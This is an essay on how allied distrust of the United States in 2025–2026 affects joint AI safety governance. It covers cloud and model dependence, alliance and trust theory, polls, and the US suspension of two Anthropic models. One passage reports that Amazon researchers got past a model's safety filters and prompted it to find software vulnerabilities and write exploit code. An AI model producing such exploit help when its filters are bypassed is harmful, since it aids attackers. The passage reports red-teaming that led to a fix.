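# Does allied distrust of the United States weaken joint AI safety governance?

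## What allied distrust means and what joint AI safety governance would require

Joint AI safety governance is work by several governments to find and limit the dangers of advanced AI. Most of it concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time, and frontier labs, the companies that train them. Three of the leading labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are American or belong to an American company. America's allies use these labs' models, often on American cloud services, and need the agreement of the labs or the US government to test them thoroughly. In 2025 and 2026, several allied governments came to doubt that this access would last.

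Allied distrust is an allied government's doubt that the US government or US labs will keep their commitments or respect its interests. People disagree about how it affects AI safety work. Some think it weakens cooperation because governments withhold secrets from a partner they distrust. Others think it strengthens governance because it pushes allies to build rules and testing bodies they would otherwise have left to the Americans. Trust may also matter little compared with bargaining power and American policy.

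### Who depends on whom

Dependence is reliance on US models, chips or cloud services that a country could not replace quickly. It differs among the three. For models, *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, Data Party THU's summary of Stanford University's annual survey of the field, lists 50 landmark models released in 2025 from the United States, 31 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France and the United Kingdom. This count weights modest and frontier models equally, so it probably overstates the standing of the countries at the bottom. On these figures, nearly every American ally is a middle power, a state with real economic or diplomatic weight but no leading frontier lab of its own.

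The United States also depends on others for AI chips. American firms such as Nvidia design most of the leading chips, but one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all of them, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. US control over who gets the chips comes from American chip design and from law, above all export controls, the national rules that restrict sending technology abroad or giving it to foreign nationals.

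The starkest figures are for cloud services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold more than 70% of the European market and European firms about 15%, according to a draft European Commission text of June 2026 reported in Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026). Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) gives closely matching figures. It found that European providers more than tripled their local revenue between 2017 and 2024, but their share fell from 29% to 15% because the market grew sixfold. The three American companies may also depend on Europe, since 70% of a market worth €61 billion is roughly €43 billion a year.

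A large market share gives the seller's government power over the buyers only under certain conditions, which Farrell and Newman (2019) set out in *Weaponised interdependence*. Networks that carry money, data or goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining where everyone else already is. A state with physical or legal authority over a hub can read what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarizes the idea as using one's position in a network for a bargaining advantage. The state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub, and Farrell and Newman's two cases differ on this point. Through SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions, the United States and its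 allies could both monitor transactions and exclude others, as long as they agreed. The United States could monitor the internet without anyone's consent, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off.

American cloud and model providers look much like such hubs, because their customers' data passes through their servers and they can close accounts. The legal part of the argument has changed since 2019, because export controls now let Washington cut off access to frontier models, as the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed. Farrell and Newman make an exception for goods with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. A model comes close to that exception if anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), since nobody can recall a copy.

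### Distrust, dependence and resentment

Debates about Europe and American technology tend to run four things together: distrust of the US government, distrust of US labs, dependence and resentment.

An ally that distrusts the US government expects officials to cut off access, use it as leverage in a trade dispute, or drop a joint project after an election. Distrust of US labs concerns how companies will behave, such as whether they will hide bad test results or loosen their safety policies when a competitor gets ahead. An ally can hold one kind of distrust without the other. A minister may consider a lab candid and still fear a government order that the lab would have to obey. The two also need different remedies, because an audit or a disclosure law can deal with an evasive company but doesn't bind the US Commerce Department.

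A country can depend heavily on a partner for supplies and still trust it. Dependence determines how much a betrayal would hurt, while distrust is about how likely a betrayal seems. Resentment also differs from distrust, because it is anger at past treatment or unequal standing. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 and applied them to foreign firms, the French finance minister Bruno Le Maire, quoted by Farrell and Newman, objected that it was not the "economic policeman of the planet". He was complaining about rank rather than predicting American behavior, and a government that resents American conduct may still find it quite predictable.

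Much of the evidence on European attitudes mixes the four. The turn towards local cloud providers, for example, is part of the pursuit of digital sovereignty, a state's ability to control, or freely choose, the technology on which it relies. The chief sovereignty officer of T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT services arm, attributes the turn to worry about strategic dependence, caused by the International Criminal Court's temporary loss of access to Microsoft services and by limits on exports of some AI models. Both causes suggest distrust of Washington, but other reported causes do not. 凤凰网's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters report with this explanation, also lists recent cloud outages, which have nothing to do with politics, and Le Monde Informatique points to EU rules that make banks and other firms monitor their outside suppliers. T-Systems reports a more than fourfold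 rise in demand for its sovereign cloud since mid-2025, and the software firm Nextcloud reports a fivefold rise in demand since the start of Donald Trump's second term. Both companies sell the alternative, and both figures describe growth in a segment that holds a small part of the market. The figures show hedging, the practice of keeping a partnership while building alternatives in case it fails, but they don't show how much of it comes from distrust.

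Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) gives the standard account of what a state has to fear from its own ally. It distinguishes abandonment, where the ally fails to honour its obligation, from entrapment, where the ally drags the state into a conflict over interests it does not share, or shares only in part. (Snyder credits both terms to Michael Mandelbaum.) Reducing either risk increases the other, because a state that binds itself closely to its ally is harder to abandon but easier to entrap. Snyder also noted that dependence within NATO was unequal. The Europeans relied on American help directly, while the Americans relied on Europe only indirectly, through their interest in containing Soviet power. Later work usually attributes the fear of entrapment to the stronger ally and the fear of abandonment to the weaker, but Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Risks of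 Entrapment*, argue that a weaker ally can have both fears at once if the stronger one's actions endanger it. In AI, abandonment would mean that Washington withdraws models, chips or its testers' help. Entrapment would mean that an ally which has tied its chip and cloud rules to America's ends up enforcing a China policy it would not have chosen.

### What cooperation asks a government to give up

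In **shared evaluation**, several governments test AI models with common methods, access or results. Its main forum, the International Network, began in November 2024, when Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

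Three public bodies matter most in what follows. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, evaluates AI models for the British government. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs most US export controls. An ally that works with CAISI is therefore dealing with the same department that can cut off its access to US exports. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It has the legal power to demand information from labs, while evaluators that work by agreement rely on labs to provide it voluntarily.

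To test a model well, evaluators want more access than a customer gets, including early access, versions without the usual safeguards, and time with the lab's engineers. The lab has to grant this access to foreign officials, and its home government has to allow it. The evaluators also have to show one another their methods, which become less useful if they leak, because a lab that knows the test questions can train its model on them. Detailed results are sensitive too, since a finding that a model can help with a cyberattack partly explains how to carry out the attack. And a government that accepts another's results in place of its own tests gives up some of its own judgement about what is safe at home.

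**Incident reporting**, telling an authority about harm or a near miss caused by an AI system, involves disclosing embarrassing information. If reports cross borders, a government has to tell others that a system failed in its hospitals or power grid, possibly before anyone has fixed the weakness. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that participants also disclose in advance what they would do in a crisis. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file "if-then" plans with a public registry, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources would support it. The proposal is based partly on experiments in which groups must jointly pay to avert a disaster. When players do not know where the danger point is, they stop contributing, even though they understand the stakes and would prefer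 to cooperate.

Mengesha acknowledges that participants would resist, because vague plans preserve bargaining power and a published trigger takes away discretion. The paper makes this point about companies, but it seems to hold at least as well for a government that expects to negotiate with Washington over access. Other fields have agreed on rules in advance. The International Health Regulations require states to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency gives nuclear incidents a standard classification so nobody has to argue over terms during an emergency. Those regimes had decades to build trust and common procedures, and Mengesha worries that AI governance must have both ready before the first serious accident.

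**Compute governance** means rules on who may buy, run or use large amounts of AI computing power, and checks that they are followed. It is probably the most intrusive of the three. A government has to reveal where its large data centres are and who owns and rents them. It also has to give up some freedom to buy, sell and build, and to admit inspectors or accept monitoring built into the hardware. The burden is uneven. American companies own much of the cloud capacity that Europe uses, so the US government can already learn a good deal about it, and new reporting duties would mostly help it learn more. The United States, for its part, would have to give up some of its discretion over export controls, which is what allies worry about most.

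### Trust as an assurance game

In each of these exchanges, a government risks that its partner will take what it is given and return nothing. The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. This belief makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of cooperation, because each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, and only the fear of punishment makes either cooperate. Kydd instead uses the assurance game, in which both sides prefer joint cooperation to any other outcome and hold back only if they doubt each other. In Rousseau's version, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but neither wants to wait for it if the other has wandered off.

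Let R be a government's payoff when both sides cooperate, T its payoff when it defects on a partner who cooperates, P its payoff when both defect, and S its payoff when it cooperates alone, with R > T ≥ P > S. Let p be the chance, as the government sees it, that the partner will cooperate. Cooperating then yields pR + (1−p)S on average, and defecting yields pT + (1−p)P. The first is at least as large as the second when

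p ≥ (P−S) / ((R−T) + (P−S)).

P−S is what a government loses by cooperating with a partner who defects, and R−T is what it gains by cooperating with one who cooperates. The larger the loss relative to the gain, the more trust the government needs to cooperate. Three sets of invented payoffs show how this trust threshold changes.

| Case | R | T | P | S | Lowest p at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
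| Starting point | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Protection against betrayal | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Better fallback | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3/4 |

The numbers are illustrative, and only the direction of the changes carries over to real governments. An ally that puts the chance of American cooperation at 60% holds back at the starting point. With some protection against betrayal, it cooperates, although it trusts the United States no more than before. An ally at 70% would cooperate at the starting point but stop once it had a better fallback. So a change in how much governments cooperate is weak evidence of a change in how much they trust one another. Jervis (1978) used the same logic in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, arguing that cooperation is likelier when being exploited does little harm and mutual failure to cooperate does a lot.

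A sovereignty policy can make cooperation easier or harder. Le Monde Informatique reports that European buyers now ask cloud suppliers for control of the encryption keys and the right to move their data and applications elsewhere. Such terms mainly reduce the harm if an American partner lets the customer down, which raises S and makes cooperation easier. They need not exclude American technology. S3NS, a joint venture of Google Cloud and the French defence company Thales, is part of the sovereign cloud contracts, worth up to €180 million, that the European Commission awarded in April 2026. A full domestic replacement also makes it easier to manage without any cooperation, which raises P, so cooperation then needs more trust.

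Most real policies do some of both. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act of June 2026 would sort government cloud services into four tiers of sovereignty. According to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026), American providers cannot meet the act's standards because of the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad. A ministry on a European cloud would keep working after a betrayal or if cooperation had never begun. If S and P both rise by one point from the starting case, the gap between them is unchanged and the threshold stays at 2/3. Whether a policy raises or lowers the threshold depends on which of them rises more, and that has to be judged policy by policy.

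Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, restate Kydd's game with the payoffs 1 for R, 0 for P, g for T and −l for S, and add a "bad" type of player who always defects. With the starting payoffs above, a government that puts the chance of facing a bad type at more than one third will never cooperate, since p would stay below 2/3 even if every other type cooperated. Its partner can work this out and will defect too. Serious doubt among allies is therefore enough to cause joint defection, even if the United States trusts them completely.

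The United States could, in principle, regain its allies' trust. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that a trustworthy state can prove itself with a costly signal, a step that an untrustworthy state would be less willing to risk. Speeches about partnership prove little because an untrustworthy state can make them without risk. A binding American promise to notify allies before any cut in their access to models might work, because a government that meant to use sudden cut-offs as a weapon would be worse off for making it.

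This is a simplification, because real governments can share some test results and keep others, and they deal with many partners at once and repeatedly. Repetition makes matters worse in one respect. Kydd's one-shot analysis suggested that tragic conflicts, between two states that both only wanted security, should be a small share of all conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that in repeated play they can be common even when misreadings are rare. If one side misreads a friendly act as hostile and retaliates, and the other does not know it has been misread, the retaliation looks like an unprovoked attack, and the two sides can keep retaliating for a long time. In AI safety, test results and incident reports that both sides can see are among the few things that would prevent such misreadings, but they are also what a distrustful government is slowest to share.

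## How American decisions in 2025 and 2026 affected allied trust

European governments doubted American promises on security before they had much reason to doubt those on AI. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, was at first reluctant to move away from Washington, but in a December 2025 speech he declared the end of the "Pax Americana", the order that American power had upheld since 1945. Then came the dispute over Greenland. In a speech in Munich in early 2026, according to the Bertelsmann Foundation, Merz said that the postwar order "no longer exists".

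### The Greenland dispute

Early in 2026 President Trump renewed his threats to take over Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, which is a NATO member. European governments had mostly kept their objections to him quiet, but they opposed him publicly over Greenland, according to European Pravda's *How Trump has alarmed EU and what Europeans think about war* (2026). Denmark faced a threat to its territory from its strongest ally, which differs from both of the fears in Snyder's account of alliances, abandonment and entrapment.

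Unfavourable views of the United States spread quickly in Europe. The share of people holding them ranged from 49% to 70% across the European countries YouGov polled in November 2025, and from 62% in France to 84% in Denmark by early February 2026. That was the worst result since YouGov began these surveys ten years earlier, according to Adnkronos' *USA, YouGov poll* (2026).

The loss of allied trust can't be attributed to the Greenland dispute alone, because other disputes arose in the same months. *Home Alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026), a paper for the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, also lists the American attack on Iran, pressure on Ukraine, Trump's dismissal of commitments to NATO, and planned withdrawals of American troops from Europe. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack* adds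 tariff threats and American grants to European parties close to Trump's movement. None of these causes involves AI. But after poor polling came out in June, a White House spokesperson told Axios that Trump had "restored American strength at home and abroad" (*Trump's America gets global side-eye*, 2026).

### What the polls measure

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, conducted the broadest of the recent surveys, interviewing 42,151 adults in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. Among other questions, Pew asked respondents how reliable the United States is as a partner to their own country. The table gives the percentage who answered "very" or "somewhat" reliable, as reported in *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026). The table covers the members of the International Network for which Pew has earlier figures, and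 Germany, which takes part through the EU.

| Country | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 | Change since 2021 | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 63 | 79 | 37 | −26 | −42 |
| Canada | 68 | 83 | 35 | −33 | −48 |
| France | 65 | 62 | 27 | −38 | −35 |
| Germany | 72 | 83 | 39 | −33 | −44 |
| Japan | 76 | 76 | 59 | −17 | −17 |
| Singapore | 69 | 68 | 51 | −18 | −17 |
| South Korea | 58 | 83 | 57 | −1 | −26 |
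| United Kingdom | 72 | 82 | 49 | −23 | −33 |

Wike and colleagues compare 2026 with 2022, which makes some of the falls look larger. Several allies rated the United States unusually highly in spring 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. South Korea's 26-point fall almost disappears if the comparison starts in 2021, but the falls in Canada and western Europe are large from either starting point. The Australian trend is less exact because Pew has changed its interview methods there over the years. Allied distrust is uneven, and majorities in Japan, South Korea and Singapore still call the United States reliable, as do 57% of Poles and 65% of Hungarians.

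Public trust of this kind has also recovered before. In 2018, during Trump's first term, 19% of Germans told Pew that the United States takes the interests of countries like theirs into account. That share rose to 51% in 2021 and 60% in 2023, but has now dropped to 23%. Most of the Europeans whom Kobzová and Zerka surveyed expect relations to improve once Trump leaves office. That may not reassure governments much, since a partner whose reliability changes with each election is a poor basis for ten-year plans. Besch and Varma, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, say Europeans are trying to reduce their exposure to swings in American politics. They report that senior officials now talk openly of "insurance options", including ways to stop relying on American technology.

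The ECFR poll is useful because it gave respondents more options than trust or distrust. It covered 19,481 people in 15 European countries between 30 April and 19 May 2026. Only 11% considered the United States an ally, down from 22% in November 2024, and 25% considered it a rival or an adversary. Half chose "necessary partner", a label that comes close to describing dependence without trust but doesn't imply a wish to break off relations. Only 29% thought it a good idea to replace NATO with a purely European organization.

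A later survey also found distrust alongside support for cooperation. *Unequal Trust, Shared Interests* (2026), published in October by BSt Europe, the Brussels branch of the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, reported that 64% of EU citizens regarded the United States as untrustworthy, ten percentage points more than in September 2025. The foundation's *Europe's Call for Greater Independence* (2026) had put the figure at 58% in March 2026. In the October report, 62% still wanted a deeper partnership between the EU and the United States, whichever administration was in office. National differences were again wide, with only 25% of Germans calling the United States trustworthy, compared with 60% of Romanians.

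72% of Americans consider Europe trustworthy, twice the share of Europeans who consider the United States trustworthy. But in the assurance game, one side's doubt can be enough to stop cooperation.

Polls on technology suggest that many Europeans expected a cut-off before one happened. In a survey by SWG and Polling Europe, presented to members of the European Parliament in March 2026, 86% thought it likely that the United States could restrict Europe's access to digital services, and 59% called this a "real and concrete risk", according to longform.social's *Most Europeans fear Trump could cut off digital services* (2026). The 86% figure is ambiguous because "likely could" mixes a judgement about American power with a prediction about American behaviour. The same month, YouGov found that almost two-thirds of respondents liked the idea of replacing American technology services with European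 ones but were divided on whether it was realistic, according to Scott's *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds* (2026). Support for independence is even higher when a question doesn't mention how difficult it would be. In the EU's Digital Decade survey, 82% wanted less dependence on technology from outside the EU and 85% wanted European-controlled digital infrastructure, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*.

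Polls also find distrust of American companies, though mostly in questions about privacy. When Cluster17 polled six large EU countries for Politico and the consultancy beBartlet, 84% of respondents did not trust American technology companies with their personal data and 93% did not trust Chinese ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Europeans distrust American and Chinese tech companies over their handling of data* (2026). Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026), from December, suggests that this distrust has persisted. Someone who fears that a company will sell their data does not necessarily believe that a frontier lab would hide a bad test result from a regulator.

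None of these pollsters appears to have asked whether governments should cooperate on AI safety by testing models with the Americans, sending them incident reports or accepting common checks on data centres. The nearest question is probably Bertelsmann's on deepening the partnership, and the response to it was favourable. The surveys also measure distrust among voters, whereas allied distrust here means distrust by governments. Ministers know things that voters do not, and many of them deal with American officials every week. Public opinion mainly affects what they can defend at home. Pew and ECFR had both finished interviewing before June 2026, so the distrust they measured was not a response to the one American decision that cut allies off from frontier models.

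### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 Trump issued an executive order on voluntary testing of the most advanced AI models before release. The order expressly avoided a licensing regime.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, with filters meant to block dangerous requests, especially those that would help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations that used it to find and repair weaknesses in software. The US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. An administration official told Axios, for *Scoop*, that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

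Then Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's filters and prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government. On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern.

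Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. The worldwide shutdown was therefore partly accidental, but users in Berlin or Tokyo would have lost both models even if the order had worked as written.

The official who spoke to Axios said the order was a response to the jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), and that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and the response out of proportion. It said a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Its later tests supported the objection. Every model it tried could write the same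 exploit code, including its own small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders can fairly easily check whether other labs' public models can reproduce the code.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence to export either model, ending an 18-day standoff, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week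 government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

The settlement was between one company and one government. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised its American government partners earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. It hoped this might become a template for global coordination. But it made no matching promises to allied governments, and it was still working with Washington on when its foreign partners would regain access to Mythos 5. American officials therefore knew more about frontier models after the episode, while allied officials had learned that their own access could end abruptly.

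### The legal basis

The directive used export control law, which the Commerce Department enforces through its Bureau of Industry and Security. Lutnick's letter, as Axios described it, required a licence to export the two models, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country. Ignoring it would have brought penalties. The directive reached inside the United States because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country, which is called a "deemed export".

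*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. It also warns that compliance requires much more than checking who logs in. If a company uses Fable 5 inside a sales tool or a coding assistant, a foreign employee who uses that tool has access to the controlled model without opening it directly.

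The published accounts of the letter don't identify the regulation behind it or the level of risk that would justify another such letter. Lutnick's second letter removed the licence requirement for these two models but didn't give up the authority to impose it on others. For an ally, the directive is hard to reconcile with the executive order. Within ten days, the administration had promised a voluntary system without licences and then required a licence, with no announced exception for friendly governments.

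The order also matters for joint testing because it applied to foreign governments as well as companies. On its face, it covered the British evaluators who had tested the model's safeguards weeks before.

### The "trusted partners" talks at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, three days after the suspension began. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised, mainly with Lutnick, the idea of giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Diplomats told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). A list of countries would give allied governments a status they could plan around, but a list of companies would let Washington approve a French bank while refusing the French government's own testers. The White House said only that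 it had an open line to its allies and was still addressing its security concerns about the model.

On the last day, the leaders had lunch with the heads of the AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that access was in the "mutual interest" because Europeans and Americans use each other's technology and have connected financial systems. Merz said he hoped for close coordination with Washington and added that Europe had to catch up. According to The National, the Europeans wanted to stay out of Trump's feud with Anthropic and lobby for trusted status. They treated the suspension as a reason to ask for more access to American models.

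The summit did produce some agreed language on safety. According to Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026), the leaders, including Trump, endorsed shared data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, and asked the G7's cyber experts to exchange more information about frontier models. Bitter, of the G7 Research Group in Toronto, also took the guest list, which included an AI executive from every member country, as a sign that members wanted independence. He thinks they intend to pursue both sovereignty and cooperation and reject the idea that they must choose. However, the commitments were easy to make and didn't require Washington to give anyone access to a model.

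French President Emmanuel Macron, the summit's host, expected progress on access within weeks, but by December 2026 no trusted-partner scheme for allies appears to have come into force. Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two weeks after the summit, so the most recent assessment, from October, goes too far when it says that American controls on frontier models have "only tightened" since then (Reiners, 2026, *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*). The claim has some support, because the US government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Europeans have since gained access to particular models, and the EU later got access to Mythos 5, but they still lack a general rule setting out in advance what an ally may use and when it could lose access.

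### The EU joins Pax Silica

On 23 June, while both models were still offline, the EU signed up to Pax Silica at a ceremony in the US State Department. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the AI supply chain, from critical minerals to chips, and make it less dependent on China. The date comes from *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall*, an article by ICLE, an American law and economics centre. The article welcomes the signing and criticizes the EU's plan to steer sensitive public contracts away from American cloud companies.

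France had held up EU membership, but Reiners reports that it dropped its objections after receiving informal guarantees that joining would not oblige the EU to copy American export controls on chips. France wanted to protect, for example, the equipment made by ASML, a Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. The EU's main request was for guaranteed future access to advanced American chips and AI models. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, asked for this when he went to Washington to sign, but he did not get even an informal guarantee.

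The two requests match Snyder's two fears. France was worried about entrapment and received some reassurance, though not in a form that would bind a later administration. Viola was worried about abandonment, and Washington offered no reassurance about that. The EU still signed on to an American-led AI project whose other benefits it wanted, eleven days after the clearest demonstration yet that Washington could cut off the EU's access to frontier models. The project concerns supply chains, and an agreement on minerals requires allies to share fewer secrets than an exchange of safety test results would. Still, the signing is hard to reconcile with the idea that distrust makes allies refuse all American projects.

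Relations improved little afterwards. Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, published an essay dismissing European technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive. Reiners notes that Helberg didn't address why Europeans want it. Meanwhile, the EU and Canada have been looking at ways to strengthen their joint bargaining position and find alternatives to American AI.

### A "kill switch" or a hurried response?

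Many Europeans saw the suspension as proof that Washington holds a "kill switch", a way to turn off other countries' technology at will. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament, wrote in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026) that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires". Meyers (2026), in *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Package is about reducing risk, not building strength*, was calmer but thought Europe's reliance on American-controlled technology looked increasingly naive. The fear predates the suspension. In *Get over your X*, the think tank ECFR had already imagined a Trump order in November 2026 that let the president restrict foreigners' access to cloud and AI services, with European digital rules and taxes as the pretext. The Commission had presented its package of sovereignty laws on 3 June, nine days before the directive, so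 the suspension can't have been the reason for the package, though it gave supporters a vivid example.

The Guardian's *Europe is starting to break up with US big tech* describes an earlier case, in which a member of the International Criminal Court lost her credit cards and her accounts with American companies because of American sanctions. That case fits the idea of a kill switch better than the Anthropic order does, because the American government was openly cutting off access to services to punish people for their official work.

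Reiners, who writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, thinks the fears about the June order are overblown. He says the administration heard of an alleged jailbreak, panicked, and used export controls because it had no other tool. He argues that a government trying to coerce its allies has less self-destructive ways to do it than ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling. The sequence of events mostly supports his account. Officials first asked Anthropic to delay the release, issued the order only after a specific security report, and lifted it once the company had a new filter in place. American customers lost access to the models too. None of the accounts of the Evian summit mentions a concession that Washington wanted in exchange for restoring access, though the summit would have been a convenient place to ask for one. Uljan Sharka, who runs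 the European AI company Domyn, also declined to blame Trump and thought that Anthropic's talk of its models' hacking abilities had forced the government to act.

The claim that Washington had only one tool may explain why Commerce used export controls, but not why it used them so broadly. Export rules often treat allies more leniently than rivals, but the directive put British government testers and Chinese companies in the same position. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, mocked the government for treating them alike while it favoured selling advanced chips to China. Haste could explain the broad ban. If so, allies were cut off partly because nobody had considered them, as a ban on all foreigners is quicker to write than one with exceptions.

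Some Americans suspected that the June order was aimed at Anthropic rather than at foreigners. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as a continuation of this dispute. Ball could not tell whether it was a legal attack on the company or "extreme national-security hawkery". The government's request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 counts somewhat against the idea that Anthropic was being punished, although OpenAI did not receive an order. If Anthropic was the target, allied governments lost access because of a dispute that didn't involve them.

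These accounts differ about motive, and they call for different remedies. If Washington was using access to models as leverage, allies can protect themselves only by having something it wants or by needing it less. If it acted in haste, a better procedure, such as advance notice or an exception for allied governments and their evaluators, would remove much of the danger. Reiners recommends that the United States guarantee access. But his account makes Viola's failure in Washington harder to explain. An administration that did not intend to use access as a weapon would have lost little by promising not to, perhaps with an exception for real emergencies, yet this one declined to promise even informally. Officials may have been unwilling to commit themselves on a matter of national security that they barely understood yet. Reiners himself, however, concludes that Washington wants its allies'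 loyalty to American technology while "reserving the right to leverage its dominance when convenient", so even an ally that accepts his whole account of the events of June has good reason to worry about the next order.

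## The case that distrust weakens joint safety governance

In the pessimistic view, distrust weakens joint safety governance in five steps. Allies that distrust Washington stop sharing sensitive test results, so they need their own standards and testers. They also fund their own frontier developers and, in the meantime, adopt Chinese models that nobody can switch off. Finally, they stop believing American warnings about dangerous models because they suspect a commercial or political motive.

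Most of the writers cited for these steps were discussing trade, industry or cybersecurity and said little about joint safety work. *The sovereignty trap* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, is an exception. It warns that national AI policies built around sovereignty may undermine collective governance and make efforts to reduce risk less effective. But it predicts this harm rather than documenting it, and it came out almost two years before the June 2026 suspension.

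### Withheld test results

Suppose British testers find a way around the safeguards of an American model. They would normally tell CAISI, which could check the finding and press the lab to fix the flaw. In June, however, Washington responded to a report of this kind by barring all foreigners from two models. Testers who report a similar finding now risk losing access to the model, both for themselves and for every British company that uses it. A distrustful government might delay the report, remove the useful details or say nothing.

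This is an inference from the June order, and no case of an ally withholding a result appears to be public. There is also some evidence against it, since six weeks after the order the British and American evaluators published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But that was an easy case, because it exposed no American lab's secrets and put no British access at risk. A serious flaw in an unreleased American model would be a harder test. If allied testers took increasingly long to report such flaws to CAISI, that would support the pessimists.

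An ally would find it difficult to report a serious jailbreak to an American lab without the US government learning of it, at least if the lab is Anthropic, which has promised to notify the government promptly of such flaws. To keep a finding from American officials, the ally would probably have to keep it from the company too, leaving the flaw unfixed.

### Separate standards and scarce experts

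Governments that don't share results with each other must each produce their own. Mengesha, writing about preparation for AI emergencies, warns that organizations planning alone may duplicate work, adopt incompatible procedures and leave critical gaps. That argument concerns labs, regulators and infrastructure operators, so applying it to allied governments is an extrapolation.

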